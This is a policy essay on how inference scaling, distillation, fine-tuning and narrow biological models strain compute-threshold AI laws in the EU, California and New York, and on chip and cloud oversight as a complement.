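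Keeping the method secret would then matter more than any law. If it leaked, Byrnes expects so many people to take it up that nobody would have time to prepare. Someone could also steal the trained model, and since a thief would not need to train anything, regulators would have no training compute to measure. Barnett notes that the files for the best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, and that once anyone has trained a dangerous model, its owner may be unable to prove to other states that every copy is gone.

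## What if capability comes from compute spent while a model is running?

Someone who steals a model or downloads an open-weight one can spend their whole budget on running it. A model performs better with more compute per task, and no threshold in force counts that compute.

The simplest way to use more compute while a model is running is to let it reason for longer. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes about two FLOP per active parameter. A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can break a problem into parts and catch its own mistakes. OpenAI announced its first, o1, in September 2024. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla (2026) reports in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that, on three tests of mathematics and science, reasoning models did as well as ordinary models of similar scale trained with ten times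 the compute.

A user can also ask for many attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries on average, a hundred independent attempts will include a success 63% of the time, and three hundred will include one 95% of the time. Someone still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, and more attempts won't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

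Many copies of a model can also divide up a job. An AI *agent* works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. A thousand agents can look for flaws in a thousand programs at once. Ansari argues in *Beyond Training* (2026) that much of an agent's ability comes from the software around the model, which supplies its tools and memory. Parallel agents mostly add speed and breadth, though, and a step that is too hard for each agent may also be too hard for the group.

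The best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Developers were also turning to reinforcement learning then, and that counts as training compute, so the timing doesn't show how much of the gain came from inference.

### How much training can extra inference replace?

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson's 2023 estimates for techniques that trade training compute for inference compute. As a rule of thumb, they expected each technique to cut training compute about tenfold while raising inference compute somewhat more than tenfold. Each technique stops working at some point, which depends on the task.

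Repeated attempts at a problem can replace the most training compute when answers are easy to check. A computer can run a program against tests or verify a formal proof with very little compute, and for such tasks Villalobos and Atkinson thought a millionfold increase in inference compute could replace a thousandfold increase in training compute. When answers are hard to check, repeated attempts could replace at most a tenfold increase in training compute, and this took about 28 times as much inference compute. With tree search, which game-playing programs use to look many moves ahead, increasing inference compute about 40-fold could replace a 40-fold increase in training compute, but the gain disappeared as a program approached perfect play.

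Among the dangers that lawmakers worry about, inference should substitute well for training in hacking, because a hacker can usually tell at once whether an attack on a test machine has worked. A model's extra attempts would help much less with biological weapons, because nobody can check a recipe for one without a laboratory.

Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 analysis uses newer models. He wrote it as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to test whether inference undermines the institute's proposed compute limits. He compared how many tokens different models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth of that needed 1.6 million. He concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference, in line with the 2023 estimates.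 His two token counts differ by a factor of only about 14, so 25 is a rough figure.

Counting tokens also overstates how much extra compute a model must use at runtime to make up for less training compute. Under standard training recipes, compute per token grows with the square root of training compute, so a model trained with a tenth of the FLOP needs about a third as much compute per token. Using fourteen times as many tokens therefore takes less than five times the compute.

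Ruiloba Portilla finds two reasons for regulators to keep using training compute. Models trained with more compute scored higher at every inference budget, and in every period he studied, scores stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens. He also compared two open-weight OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which was trained with about nine times the compute. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained at least as much on some easier tests. Extra inference therefore seems least able to make up for a small training run when the problems are hard.

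But the number of tokens a model can usefully use has grown over time on most of the tests. His training figures for closed models are outside estimates, and Anthropic's disclosure showed that such estimates can be far off. He also measured only single runs, so his reassurance doesn't cover repeated attempts with filtering, the technique with the widest range in the 2023 estimates.

### Could a small training run match one a thousand times larger?

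*Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report by the philosopher Toby Ord for the Centre for the Governance of AI (Ord, 2025), sets out the most worrying version of this trade. It separates two kinds of inference that have different consequences for the law. People use *inference at deployment* to get better answers from a finished model, while developers use *inference during training* to produce material for the next model.

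For deployment, Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times more inference. Ruiloba Portilla thinks his own data slightly undermine this, yet at the rate he finds, replacing a thousandfold increase in training would take about 16,000 times the inference, close to Ord's figure. They disagree about whether the gains would stop before that point, though Ord also expects plateaus with current techniques. In an earlier version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord doubted that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times the inference. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* likewise puts the usable range at "often a few orders of magnitude."

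A smaller boost is enough to cause problems for the thresholds. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for gpt-oss-120b, is run with 100 times the usual inference. The table shows the training compute it would then match under different estimates. Ord's range assumes that ten times the inference is worth three to ten times the pretraining.

| Estimate | Training compute replaced | Equivalent training run |
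|---|---|---|
| Ord, low end | 9-fold | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, answers costly to check | 10-fold, after which more inference adds nothing | 5 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, answers cheap to check | 10-fold | 5 × 10^25 |
| Ruiloba Portilla | 27-fold | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Ord, high end | 100-fold | 5 × 10^26 |

All of these exceed Europe's threshold for systemic risk, and two also exceed California's. On the same estimates, the model would need only two to four times its usual inference to match one trained with 10^25 FLOP. The gain would be smaller if the model already reasoned at length by default and was close to its plateau. Models with the same benchmark score may also differ in how dangerous they are.

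The next table compares how the rules would treat this model and one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and run normally.

| Rule | 5 × 10^24 FLOP, usual inference | 5 × 10^24 FLOP, 100 times the inference | 2 × 10^25 FLOP, usual inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model (10^23) | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| EU, presumption of systemic risk (10^25) | No | No | Yes |
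| Anthropic's proposed federal threshold (10^25, large developers) | No | No | Yes |
| California and South Korea (10^26) | No | No | No |

The boosted model probably outperforms the one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but only the second triggers the EU's heavier duties. The Commission could still designate the boosted model, though California could not. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for advanced models already requires developers to account for inference when they assess risk, but mostly only developers above the threshold have to assess systemic risk. He thinks California would need a new law to switch to testing capabilities.

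A developer may not know how much capability its model gains from compute spent while it is running. Laws with training-compute thresholds put duties on whoever trains a model, but a customer can decide how long the model reasons and how many attempts it makes. Once a company has released an open-weight model, it can't see how others run it.

A defender of thresholds could reply that the larger model can also use 100 times the inference, which would put it ahead again. Ord accepts this and expects the most capable systems to remain those with a lot of training compute. This is a good argument for thresholds if their purpose is to find the leading model, but not if a particular ability is dangerous in itself, since the second-best system could have it too.

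### When developers use the extra inference to train the next model

Inference during training can produce better training data. A model that reasons at length, or makes many attempts, writes better solutions than it would in one quick pass. The developer keeps the best solutions and trains a new model to produce work of that quality without the extra inference. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model.

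The Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way. Its network suggested moves quickly, and a search that called the network thousands of times used the suggestions to find stronger ones. After every 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the network to predict the stronger moves. In a 40-day run, the program played 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds of this training by Ord's calculation. The final network reached a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a professional, and 5,185 with it.

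Nobody knows whether the method works as well for language models, whose tasks rarely have an outcome as clear as winning a game. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory had yet visibly succeeded with it, and warned that the gains could run out quickly. Ruiloba Portilla couldn't observe the cycle in his data either, but he thinks the conditions for it are in place. Models have been getting smaller for a given amount of training, which makes them cheaper to run. The cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of capability has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, or a weighted average factor of 27 with one outlier excluded.

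Europe's total includes some of this inference because it counts the generation of synthetic data. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, compute counts if it contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. Suppose a developer has a model with 200 billion parameters that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The model generates 100 tokens of reasoning and rejected answers for each token the developer keeps. Producing 10^12 kept tokens then takes about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and training on them takes only about 10^24. If the Commission counts all the generation, the total is about 4.6 × 10^25, more than four times its threshold. California's statute does not list synthetic data among the compute to count, so a developer could argue that its total there is only about 6 × 10^24.

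Some in the industry also want Europe to stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that this compute has no direct connection to the data used in a training run, because developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset. The accounting problem is real, but in the example the model gets better because the developer throws most of the writing away, so leaving out the compute spent on the discarded writing would hide nearly all of the effort.

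Counting the compute would not by itself tell the public much. Ord notes that the EU's threshold requires oversight only when a developer places the model on the European market, so a company could keep improving a model internally without outsiders knowing. He thinks this would leave governments unsure whether progress was speeding up. He also thinks companies should have to disclose what their systems can do and how they plan to improve them. Ansari cites legal research concluding that the AI Act does cover systems used internally, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how the Act's duties would apply to inference.

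### Systems that go on learning

The examples so far assume that training ends. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) points out that agents that learn continuously blur the line between training and inference. If an agent solves a problem and then updates its parameters to remember the solution, the computation it used to solve the problem was part of both inference and training.

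The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) partly address this by treating the provider's later work on a model as part of the same lifecycle as its large pretraining run, so the compute for that work could in principle be added to a running total. Suppose a company releases a model at 5 × 10^24 FLOP and uses 600 H100s to keep training it on what its users do. The total would pass 10^25, the European threshold, after about eight months, and 10^26 after more than twelve years. The company's deadline for notifying the Commission would therefore begin while the model was already in ordinary use.

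An agent can also improve without any change to its parameters, by saving notes on what worked or writing itself a new tool, and using them next time. The compute used to produce those notes does not update the model, so it would not count as training under the Commission's definition. Another agent could read the same notes without anyone knowing how much inference went into them. According to the paper on autonomous agents, regulators can't simply add a second threshold for inference, partly because it is often unclear where one run ends and the next begins. Several organisations could also share the work, and researchers understand how ability grows with inference much less well than how it grows with training.

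### Does the cost of inference limit the danger?

Training is a one-off expense, but a user who wants 100 times as much inference compute pays for it on every task. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, think this recurring expense may discourage developers from using inference to evade the thresholds. Ord adds that with 100 times the inference per task, a company's chips can run only 1% as many copies, so a new system would affect the world more slowly. It might also cost more than the people it could replace, which would give governments time to study it first.

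Chips for running models are also scarce. In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, though Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year. If dangerous use needed a large share of that capacity, only a few companies and governments could carry it out, and others could monitor them.

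The argument works for uses that need millions of tasks. If the 200-billion-parameter model discussed earlier normally uses 10,000 tokens per answer, then with 100 times the inference it would use a million tokens, or about 4 × 10^17 FLOP. An H100 running at its training speed would finish one such answer in 17 minutes. A company handling a million of these tasks a day would need about 12,000 H100s at that speed, and probably many more in practice, because chips often run models less efficiently than they train them.

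A criminal with one important task would need a single chip. If an H100 rents for about $1.44 an hour, the task would cost about 40 cents, or $4 if the chip ran at a tenth of its training speed. Even the millionfold increase that Villalobos and Atkinson thought useful for easily checked answers would cost $4,000 to $40,000 per problem. Ord likewise argues that stolen parameters are worth less to someone who wants to run a large service, because the thief still has to pay for inference, but that more models become useful to someone seeking help with a few steps towards a chemical or biological weapon.

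Teams of agents fall somewhere in between. A thousand copies of the same model, each writing 50 tokens a second for a week, would perform about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.25% of the compute used to train the model. They would need about 50 H100s if the chips ran as fast as they do in training, or 500 if they ran a tenth as fast. Cloud companies routinely rent out that many. Ord points out that inference, unlike a large training run, doesn't have to happen in one place, so he expects the monitoring of data centres and cloud customers to work less well.

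### Proposals to regulate inference

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Nicholas Caputo (2025) of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats inference as part of a wider problem with laws that assume bigger pretraining runs drive progress. He argues that Europe's rules work in practice because officials know which few companies to watch. If pretraining reached a limit, more companies would catch up with the leaders and each would look for its own way to advance, so officials might not know which models to examine. He also objects that the AI Act covers "models" when the danger increasingly comes from systems built around them.

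The limit he thought might be near has not appeared so far. OpenAI's pretraining improved faster in 2026 than before. But his legal argument holds even if pretraining keeps improving, as long as inference adds to what a model can do.

One of his suggestions is to count all the compute used to develop and run a model. Cloud companies would report customers whose inference exceeded the model's training compute by some margin, unless the customer was authorised or trusted. He acknowledges that this would be intrusive, since someone would have to find out what the compute was for, and that dangerous uses might not need unusual amounts. The earlier figures suggest that the second concern is justified. For a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a customer could run 12 million of the long tasks described above before using as much compute as the training did. The rule would therefore flag a popular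 chatbot but miss a small criminal group.

Pistillo and Villalobos would instead convert unusually heavy inference into training compute and add it to the model's total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP per request, and its developer raises that to 10^15. (They call this a thousandfold increase, but their figures make it ten-thousandfold.) They treat the excess as equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute, so the model counts as 10^26 FLOP. This measures the extra capability on the scale the law already uses, but the same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. The method would also require an agreed conversion rate, and the published rates in the example above differ by a factor of eleven.

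Ord proposes a second, lower threshold as an alternative. The law would cover models above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and also models above about 10^24 whose developers had trained them to make good use of long reasoning. This could be applied before release without monitoring users. It would cover the model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but also a great many others, because nearly every developer now trains its models to reason. Ord concedes that it would blur the clear line that makes thresholds useful.

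Controls on the running model are another option. Ansari's *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, rates 20 such controls by how close they are to use, drawing on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Companies already sell the technology for 15 of them, including records of the reasoning tokens in each request, limits on how fast a customer can send requests, filters on outputs, and ways to suspend a running system. Cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer still needs research, and measuring the energy used by each request is speculative.

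Ansari's count of 15 reflects whether the technology is in commercial use, not whether a regulator could rely on it. Ansari assigned the ratings, and a second rater checked only seven of the 20, agreeing exactly on five. Most of the controls also need the company running the model to cooperate, and none was adequate against a capable government that chose to evade them. Records of each request could show a provider that one customer was using 100 times the normal amount of reasoning, but a mathematician working on a hard problem would look the same. Customers could also split the work between accounts, and reading requests to tell dangerous use from legitimate use would intrude on the privacy of other customers.

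These controls are weakest for open-weight models. Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards trained into a model, and someone who runs a downloaded copy on their own hardware has no provider to keep records, limit requests or shut the system down.

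## Can a small model derived from a large one stay below the threshold?

A small model derived from a large one can usually stay below the threshold. A developer who can use a strong existing model doesn't have to repeat its training, and no threshold in force clearly counts the large model's compute toward the total for a small model trained on its outputs.

In distillation, a small model (the *student*) learns from text written by a larger one (the *teacher*). The text contains worked solutions, which teach more per token than ordinary web pages. Anyone with an account can collect such text, although the teacher's owner may forbid using it to train other models. A developer can easily combine distillation with fine-tuning by downloading an open-weight model and fine-tuning it on a stronger model's answers.

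### What the last step costs

DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. It fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The table compares R1 with three of these smaller models on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024) and on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions. The compute figures use the rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token, and assume 5,000 tokens per example and one pass through the examples.

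| Model | Compute behind the starting model | Compute added by distillation | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 3.3 × 10^24 | none | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 3.5 × 10^24 | about 8 × 10^20 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | about 9 × 10^23 | about 2 × 10^20 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | about 2 × 10^23 | about 4 × 10^19 | 28.9% | 33.8% |

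One H100 could do the added training for the largest student in under a month. But that student came close to R1 only because Alibaba had already used about as much compute to train its starting model as DeepSeek had used to train R1's starting model. Students whose starting models had used less compute fell much further behind, and the smallest scored little better than random guessing on the four-choice science questions.

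A team from Stanford, the University of Washington and other institutions used even less compute for the last step. Its model s1, also from early 2025, started from a version of the same 32-billion-parameter model and was trained on only 1,000 examples, with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 10^19 FLOP. The starting model solved 8 of the 30 competition problems. When made to reason for longer, s1 solved 17, and the Gemini model solved 22. Google has not published the Gemini model's training compute.

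Neither case shows that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can match a teacher trained with 10^26. Older experiments collected by Pistillo and Villalobos support a smaller saving. The best distilled models used 60% less compute than ordinary models of equal performance, and some students were about ten times smaller than their teachers. If distillation cut training compute tenfold, a 10^24 FLOP student would perform like an ordinary 10^25 FLOP model, which is about where the EU's presumption of systemic risk begins.

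### How quickly do open models catch up?

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In August it had estimated that one top gaming card could run models as good as the best models of six to twelve months before. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released that month, is an example. It needs 16 gigabytes of memory, and OpenAI said it performed about as well on common tests as its o3-mini, released at the end of January. Training gpt-oss-20b took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, one-ninth of the estimated 5 × 10^24 used for the larger gpt-oss model.

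These lags probably understate slightly how far small models trail large ones, because developers can tune a model towards well-known tests. They also combine the effects of distillation, better algorithms and larger budgets. But if dangerous abilities spread at the same rate, one that first appeared in a large model in January would reach downloadable models around April and could reach models that run on gaming cards by the end of the year. California reviews its definitions once a year, so the ability could spread this far between reviews.

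### What each law counts

California adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to a model's original training compute. New York's amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does nearly the same. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original law in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026. According to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, the amended definition of a frontier model is almost a copy of California's.

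A company that fine-tunes a frontier model may not have any duties as a frontier developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, at least the threshold amount of compute to train the model. So someone who downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and adds 10^21 has modified a frontier model but is probably not a frontier developer. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that firms are exempt if they only use, host or build applications on other companies' models. Cooley is more cautious about firms that fine-tune or retrain models, and advises them to check whether the act covers them.

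New York also came closest to a rule on distillation. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the law signed in December covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. It defined distillation broadly, as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The March amendment deleted the distillation clause. A regulator could still try to argue that distillation is one of the "other material modifications" the law counts, but the deletion makes that argument harder. The argument is also weak because a distilled model has its own parameters and is not a modified copy of the larger one.

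Europe's rules are more detailed. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't know or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. The criterion is only indicative, and Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) says it applies only to later modifiers, never to the original provider. The Commission describes a third as a high bar that will leave most fine-tuning outside the rules.

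The one-third bar leaves a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company releases an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which would normally create a presumption of systemic risk. But the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so it isn't the modified model's provider, and the first company didn't make that model. Neither would have to notify the Commission.

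For distillation, the European Commission counts the compute a teacher model uses to generate training text for the student, unless the text is publicly accessible. This includes discarded text, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission does not count the compute that trained the teacher.

### One student, several answers

Suppose a developer trains a student from scratch with 10^24 FLOP, using 10^12 tokens generated by a teacher whose own training took slightly more than 10^26 FLOP. If the teacher has 500 billion active parameters, generating each token takes about 10^12 FLOP, so generating the student's training data takes about 10^24 FLOP, as much as training the student. If the developer keeps only a tenth of the generated tokens, generating enough of them takes about 10^25 FLOP.

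| Rule | What counts | Result for the student |
|---|---|---|
| EU, student made by another company | 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.1 × 10^25 with the discarded text | Ordinary general-purpose duties; presumption of systemic risk only in the second case |
| EU, student made by the teacher's own developer | The same, unless the Commission treats the student as a later version of the teacher | Systemic-risk duties if it does |
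| California, and New York as amended | About 10^24 FLOP | Not covered |
| New York as signed in December 2025 | Distillation costing more than $5 million | Not covered at about $1 million; covered if the cost includes writing and discarding 10^13 tokens |

The dollar figures are based on an assumed cost of $100 million for a 10^26 FLOP run. At that rate, New York's deleted clause would have started to cover distillation only at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the deletion weakened the law less than it might seem.

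The second row of the table depends on an unclear passage in the guidelines. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation as one reason why models are hard to tell apart. On a broad reading, a company's own student is another version of the teacher and carries the same duties. But a student with its own pretraining run could equally be a new model with a new lifecycle, and the rule that leaves out the teacher's training compute makes more sense on that reading.

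Outside companies would also struggle to count the compute used to generate their synthetic data. The guidelines ask for an estimate accurate to within 30%, but a company that buys text from a closed model rarely knows how many parameters were active. It could avoid the problem by publishing the text, since compute spent on public synthetic data doesn't count. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, the industry submission that asks Europe to stop counting synthetic data, says developers have no technical way to isolate the compute used to generate the portions that end up in training.

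### Closing the loopholes

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote in early 2025, before California and New York passed their laws. They identify four types of methods for getting more capability than a FLOP count shows: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding existing models, and using inference heavily. For the last, they propose converting the excess into training compute.

They would count fine-tuning only when it adds up to more than 15% of the original compute. The figure comes from a scaling law in which a model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. Measurements of loss vary by about 1%, so they look for a 2% improvement to be confident that it is real:

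increase in compute needed = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, or 14.4%

Like Heim and Koessler, they think that counting every small change would be impractical. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face hosted more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. They also cite research finding that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities.

But the formula describes extra pretraining, and a small amount of well-chosen data can improve a model much more than it predicts. Fine-tuning an ordinary model into s1 took 10^19 FLOP, about 0.0003% of the original compute, and doubled the number of competition problems it solved. The fine-tuning may have drawn out an ability the model already had, but a user gets the benefit either way. Any percentage rule, whether set at 15% or at Europe's one third, would fail to cover fine-tuning this small.

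Their second group covers distillation and two related methods from reinforcement learning. In *kickstarting*, a new agent learns from trained agents while also pursuing its own reward, and can surpass them. In *reincarnation*, developers reuse an earlier agent's work to train a new one faster. In one experiment, a kickstarted agent matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the usual training steps, and its final score was 42% higher.

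They offer two remedies for reuse. A law could cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold, or it could apply a threshold ten times lower to any model made this way. The first would cover the 10^24 FLOP student. The second would lower the European threshold for such models to 10^24 FLOP, exactly the student's compute, and the American one to 10^25, well above it.

Covering every student would catch many weak models. R1's smallest student solved 29% of the competition problems, compared with 80% for R1, so a safety report on the student would be of little use. A regulator would also have to establish which teacher a student had learned from, and developers can mix text from several. The lower threshold avoids that question but depends on the tenfold saving, which comes from experiments done before 2025. It would also apply to most new models if most are trained partly on other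 models' writing.

*Model expansion* adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then continues training. It saves 20% to 76% of the compute, depending on the method. Pistillo and Villalobos would halve the thresholds for such models, or cut them to a fifth to be safe, which is a modest correction compared with the others.

### The parent that regulators can reach

A distilled model can't exist until someone has built its teacher, and this matters more than the distilled model's FLOP count. If the teacher was above the threshold, its developer has already had to test it or publish a report, so a regulator can learn of a dangerous ability before any student has it. The developer can also slow copying by limiting how much text each customer collects or by hiding the model's reasoning. When a small team trains an efficient model from scratch using a better algorithm, there is no teacher,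 so a regulator has no earlier test results and no other developer to ask.

Lawmakers have made little use of this. An early 2025 version of New York's bill, on the State Senate's website, would have required safety protocols to consider whether a model could "be used to create another foundation model" in a way that produced critical risk. The amended law doesn't include this among the things a safety framework must describe, though it does include protecting unreleased parameters from theft.

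The approach also works only if the parent is above the threshold and still under its developer's control. R1 met neither condition, because it was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below both Europe's and California's thresholds, and DeepSeek released its parameters under a licence that allows distillation. If Sam McCandlish's account of Anthropic's training compute is right, some frontier Claude models are also below California's threshold, so their students would have no covered parent there either. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP for large developers, as Anthropic proposes, would cover many more parents, though it would do nothing directly about their students.

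A company could also sell only the students and keep the teacher secret, making it what Pistillo and Villalobos call an "incognito" model. California requires large developers to report on the risks of frontier models they use internally. The European Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product it sells, which arguably covers a secret teacher. Officials would still have to find out that the teacher existed. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on developers' own figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check whether developers have avoided a threshold through distillation or fine-tuning.

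### Narrow biological models

Models trained on DNA or protein sequences need a separate rule because they can be dangerous without being derived from a larger model. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its genome model Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, so the six-FLOP rule gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The protein model ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and an earlier genome model, Evo 1, took only about 10^22 FLOP.

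The EU's general-purpose category would probably exclude all three models, regardless of their compute. The European Commission's guidelines similarly exclude a 10^24 FLOP model built only to predict weather or physical systems. President Biden's order, which set a 10^23 threshold for biological data, would have covered Evo 2 and ESM3 but not Evo 1.

In 2025 a team at the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for a small virus that infects bacteria. Of the roughly 300 designs they tested, 16 produced working viruses. Those viruses can't infect people and took expert laboratory work to make, but the result shows that models trained with this little compute can help design a complete, working viral genome.

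Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data as a precaution. James Black and colleagues (2025) tested this precaution by fine-tuning the model on 110 viruses that infect humans. The fine-tuned model was better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had not seen. It was only slightly better than chance at identifying variants of the Covid-19 virus that escape the immune system, scoring 0.6 where guessing scores 0.5.

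The models that help design single proteins are smaller still. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that they had used openly available design programs to rewrite 72 proteins of concern, including toxins, and checked whether DNA suppliers' screening software recognised the new versions. Much of the software missed many of them, but after an update it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. These programs don't give a novice a weapon, because the user has to know which protein to change and how to make it. But they can help a skilled user, and they are so small that any FLOP threshold low enough to include them would also cover a large share of ordinary academic biology.

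## Would cloud and chip oversight still have anything to hold on to?

A FLOP threshold relies mostly on developers to report their own totals. Governments can also watch the hardware, because training requires chips that someone has to make, sell, house and power. AI chips are expensive, a handful of factories make nearly all the best ones, and a cluster big enough for a frontier model fills a large building. Watching the hardware could reveal a dangerous training run that no threshold covers, if the run uses enough chips to stand out.

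### What governments can see

Export controls determine which countries can buy advanced chips. The United States restricted sales to China in October 2022 and extended the restrictions a year later. According to Ansari, the rules define restricted chips by their performance and also cover the machines that make them. Officials can refuse a sale, but the controls give them no information about a chip after it is sold. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a CSET paper by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University, calls it indisputable that people are diverting chips to China and other unauthorised countries, though nobody knows how many.

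A company that can't buy restricted chips may still be able to rent them. According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the controls restrict chip sales but do not adequately address cloud access. In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act to stop adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy". The bill would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but would not require them to.

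Cloud companies can check their customers much as banks do to prevent money laundering, by asking who owns and runs each one and what it wants the chips for. Ansari describes a version in which the provider also adds up each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at a set fraction of a legal threshold, without reading the customer's code or data. President Biden's order required American providers to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models, and SB 1047 would have required checks on anyone renting enough compute to train a covered model, but neither requirement is in force.

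Providers already keep much of the information a regulator would want, because they need it for billing. They record which chips a customer used, for how long, how fast the network between them was and how much power they drew. Ansari reports that software trained on data like this identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their work. It also distinguishes training from other computing, which is much easier than telling a dangerous model from a harmless one.

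Biden's executive order required reports on where the largest computing clusters were and who owned them, but only for clusters with fast connections between machines. That requirement lapsed with the rest of the order. Officials can still look for undeclared clusters by their electricity use or their heat, which shows up in infrared images. Training BLOOM, an open language model, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. But climate simulations and other heavy computing use power in a similar way, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

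### Chips that report where they are

Location checks are the newest proposal. In a *ping-based* check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

The Chip Security Act, which eight members of Congress introduced in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025), would make some kind of location check compulsory. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism on every covered chip that a seller exports or that changes hands abroad. The mechanism could be a ping or a periodic audit. Rehman,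 who has no legal training, objects that audits at predictable times would give smugglers a chance to move the chips back first, and points out that nuclear inspectors rely on surprise.

By mid-October 2026, the House had passed its version of the annual defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Senators were considering adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, and Rehman expected a final text in December. China had already objected in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

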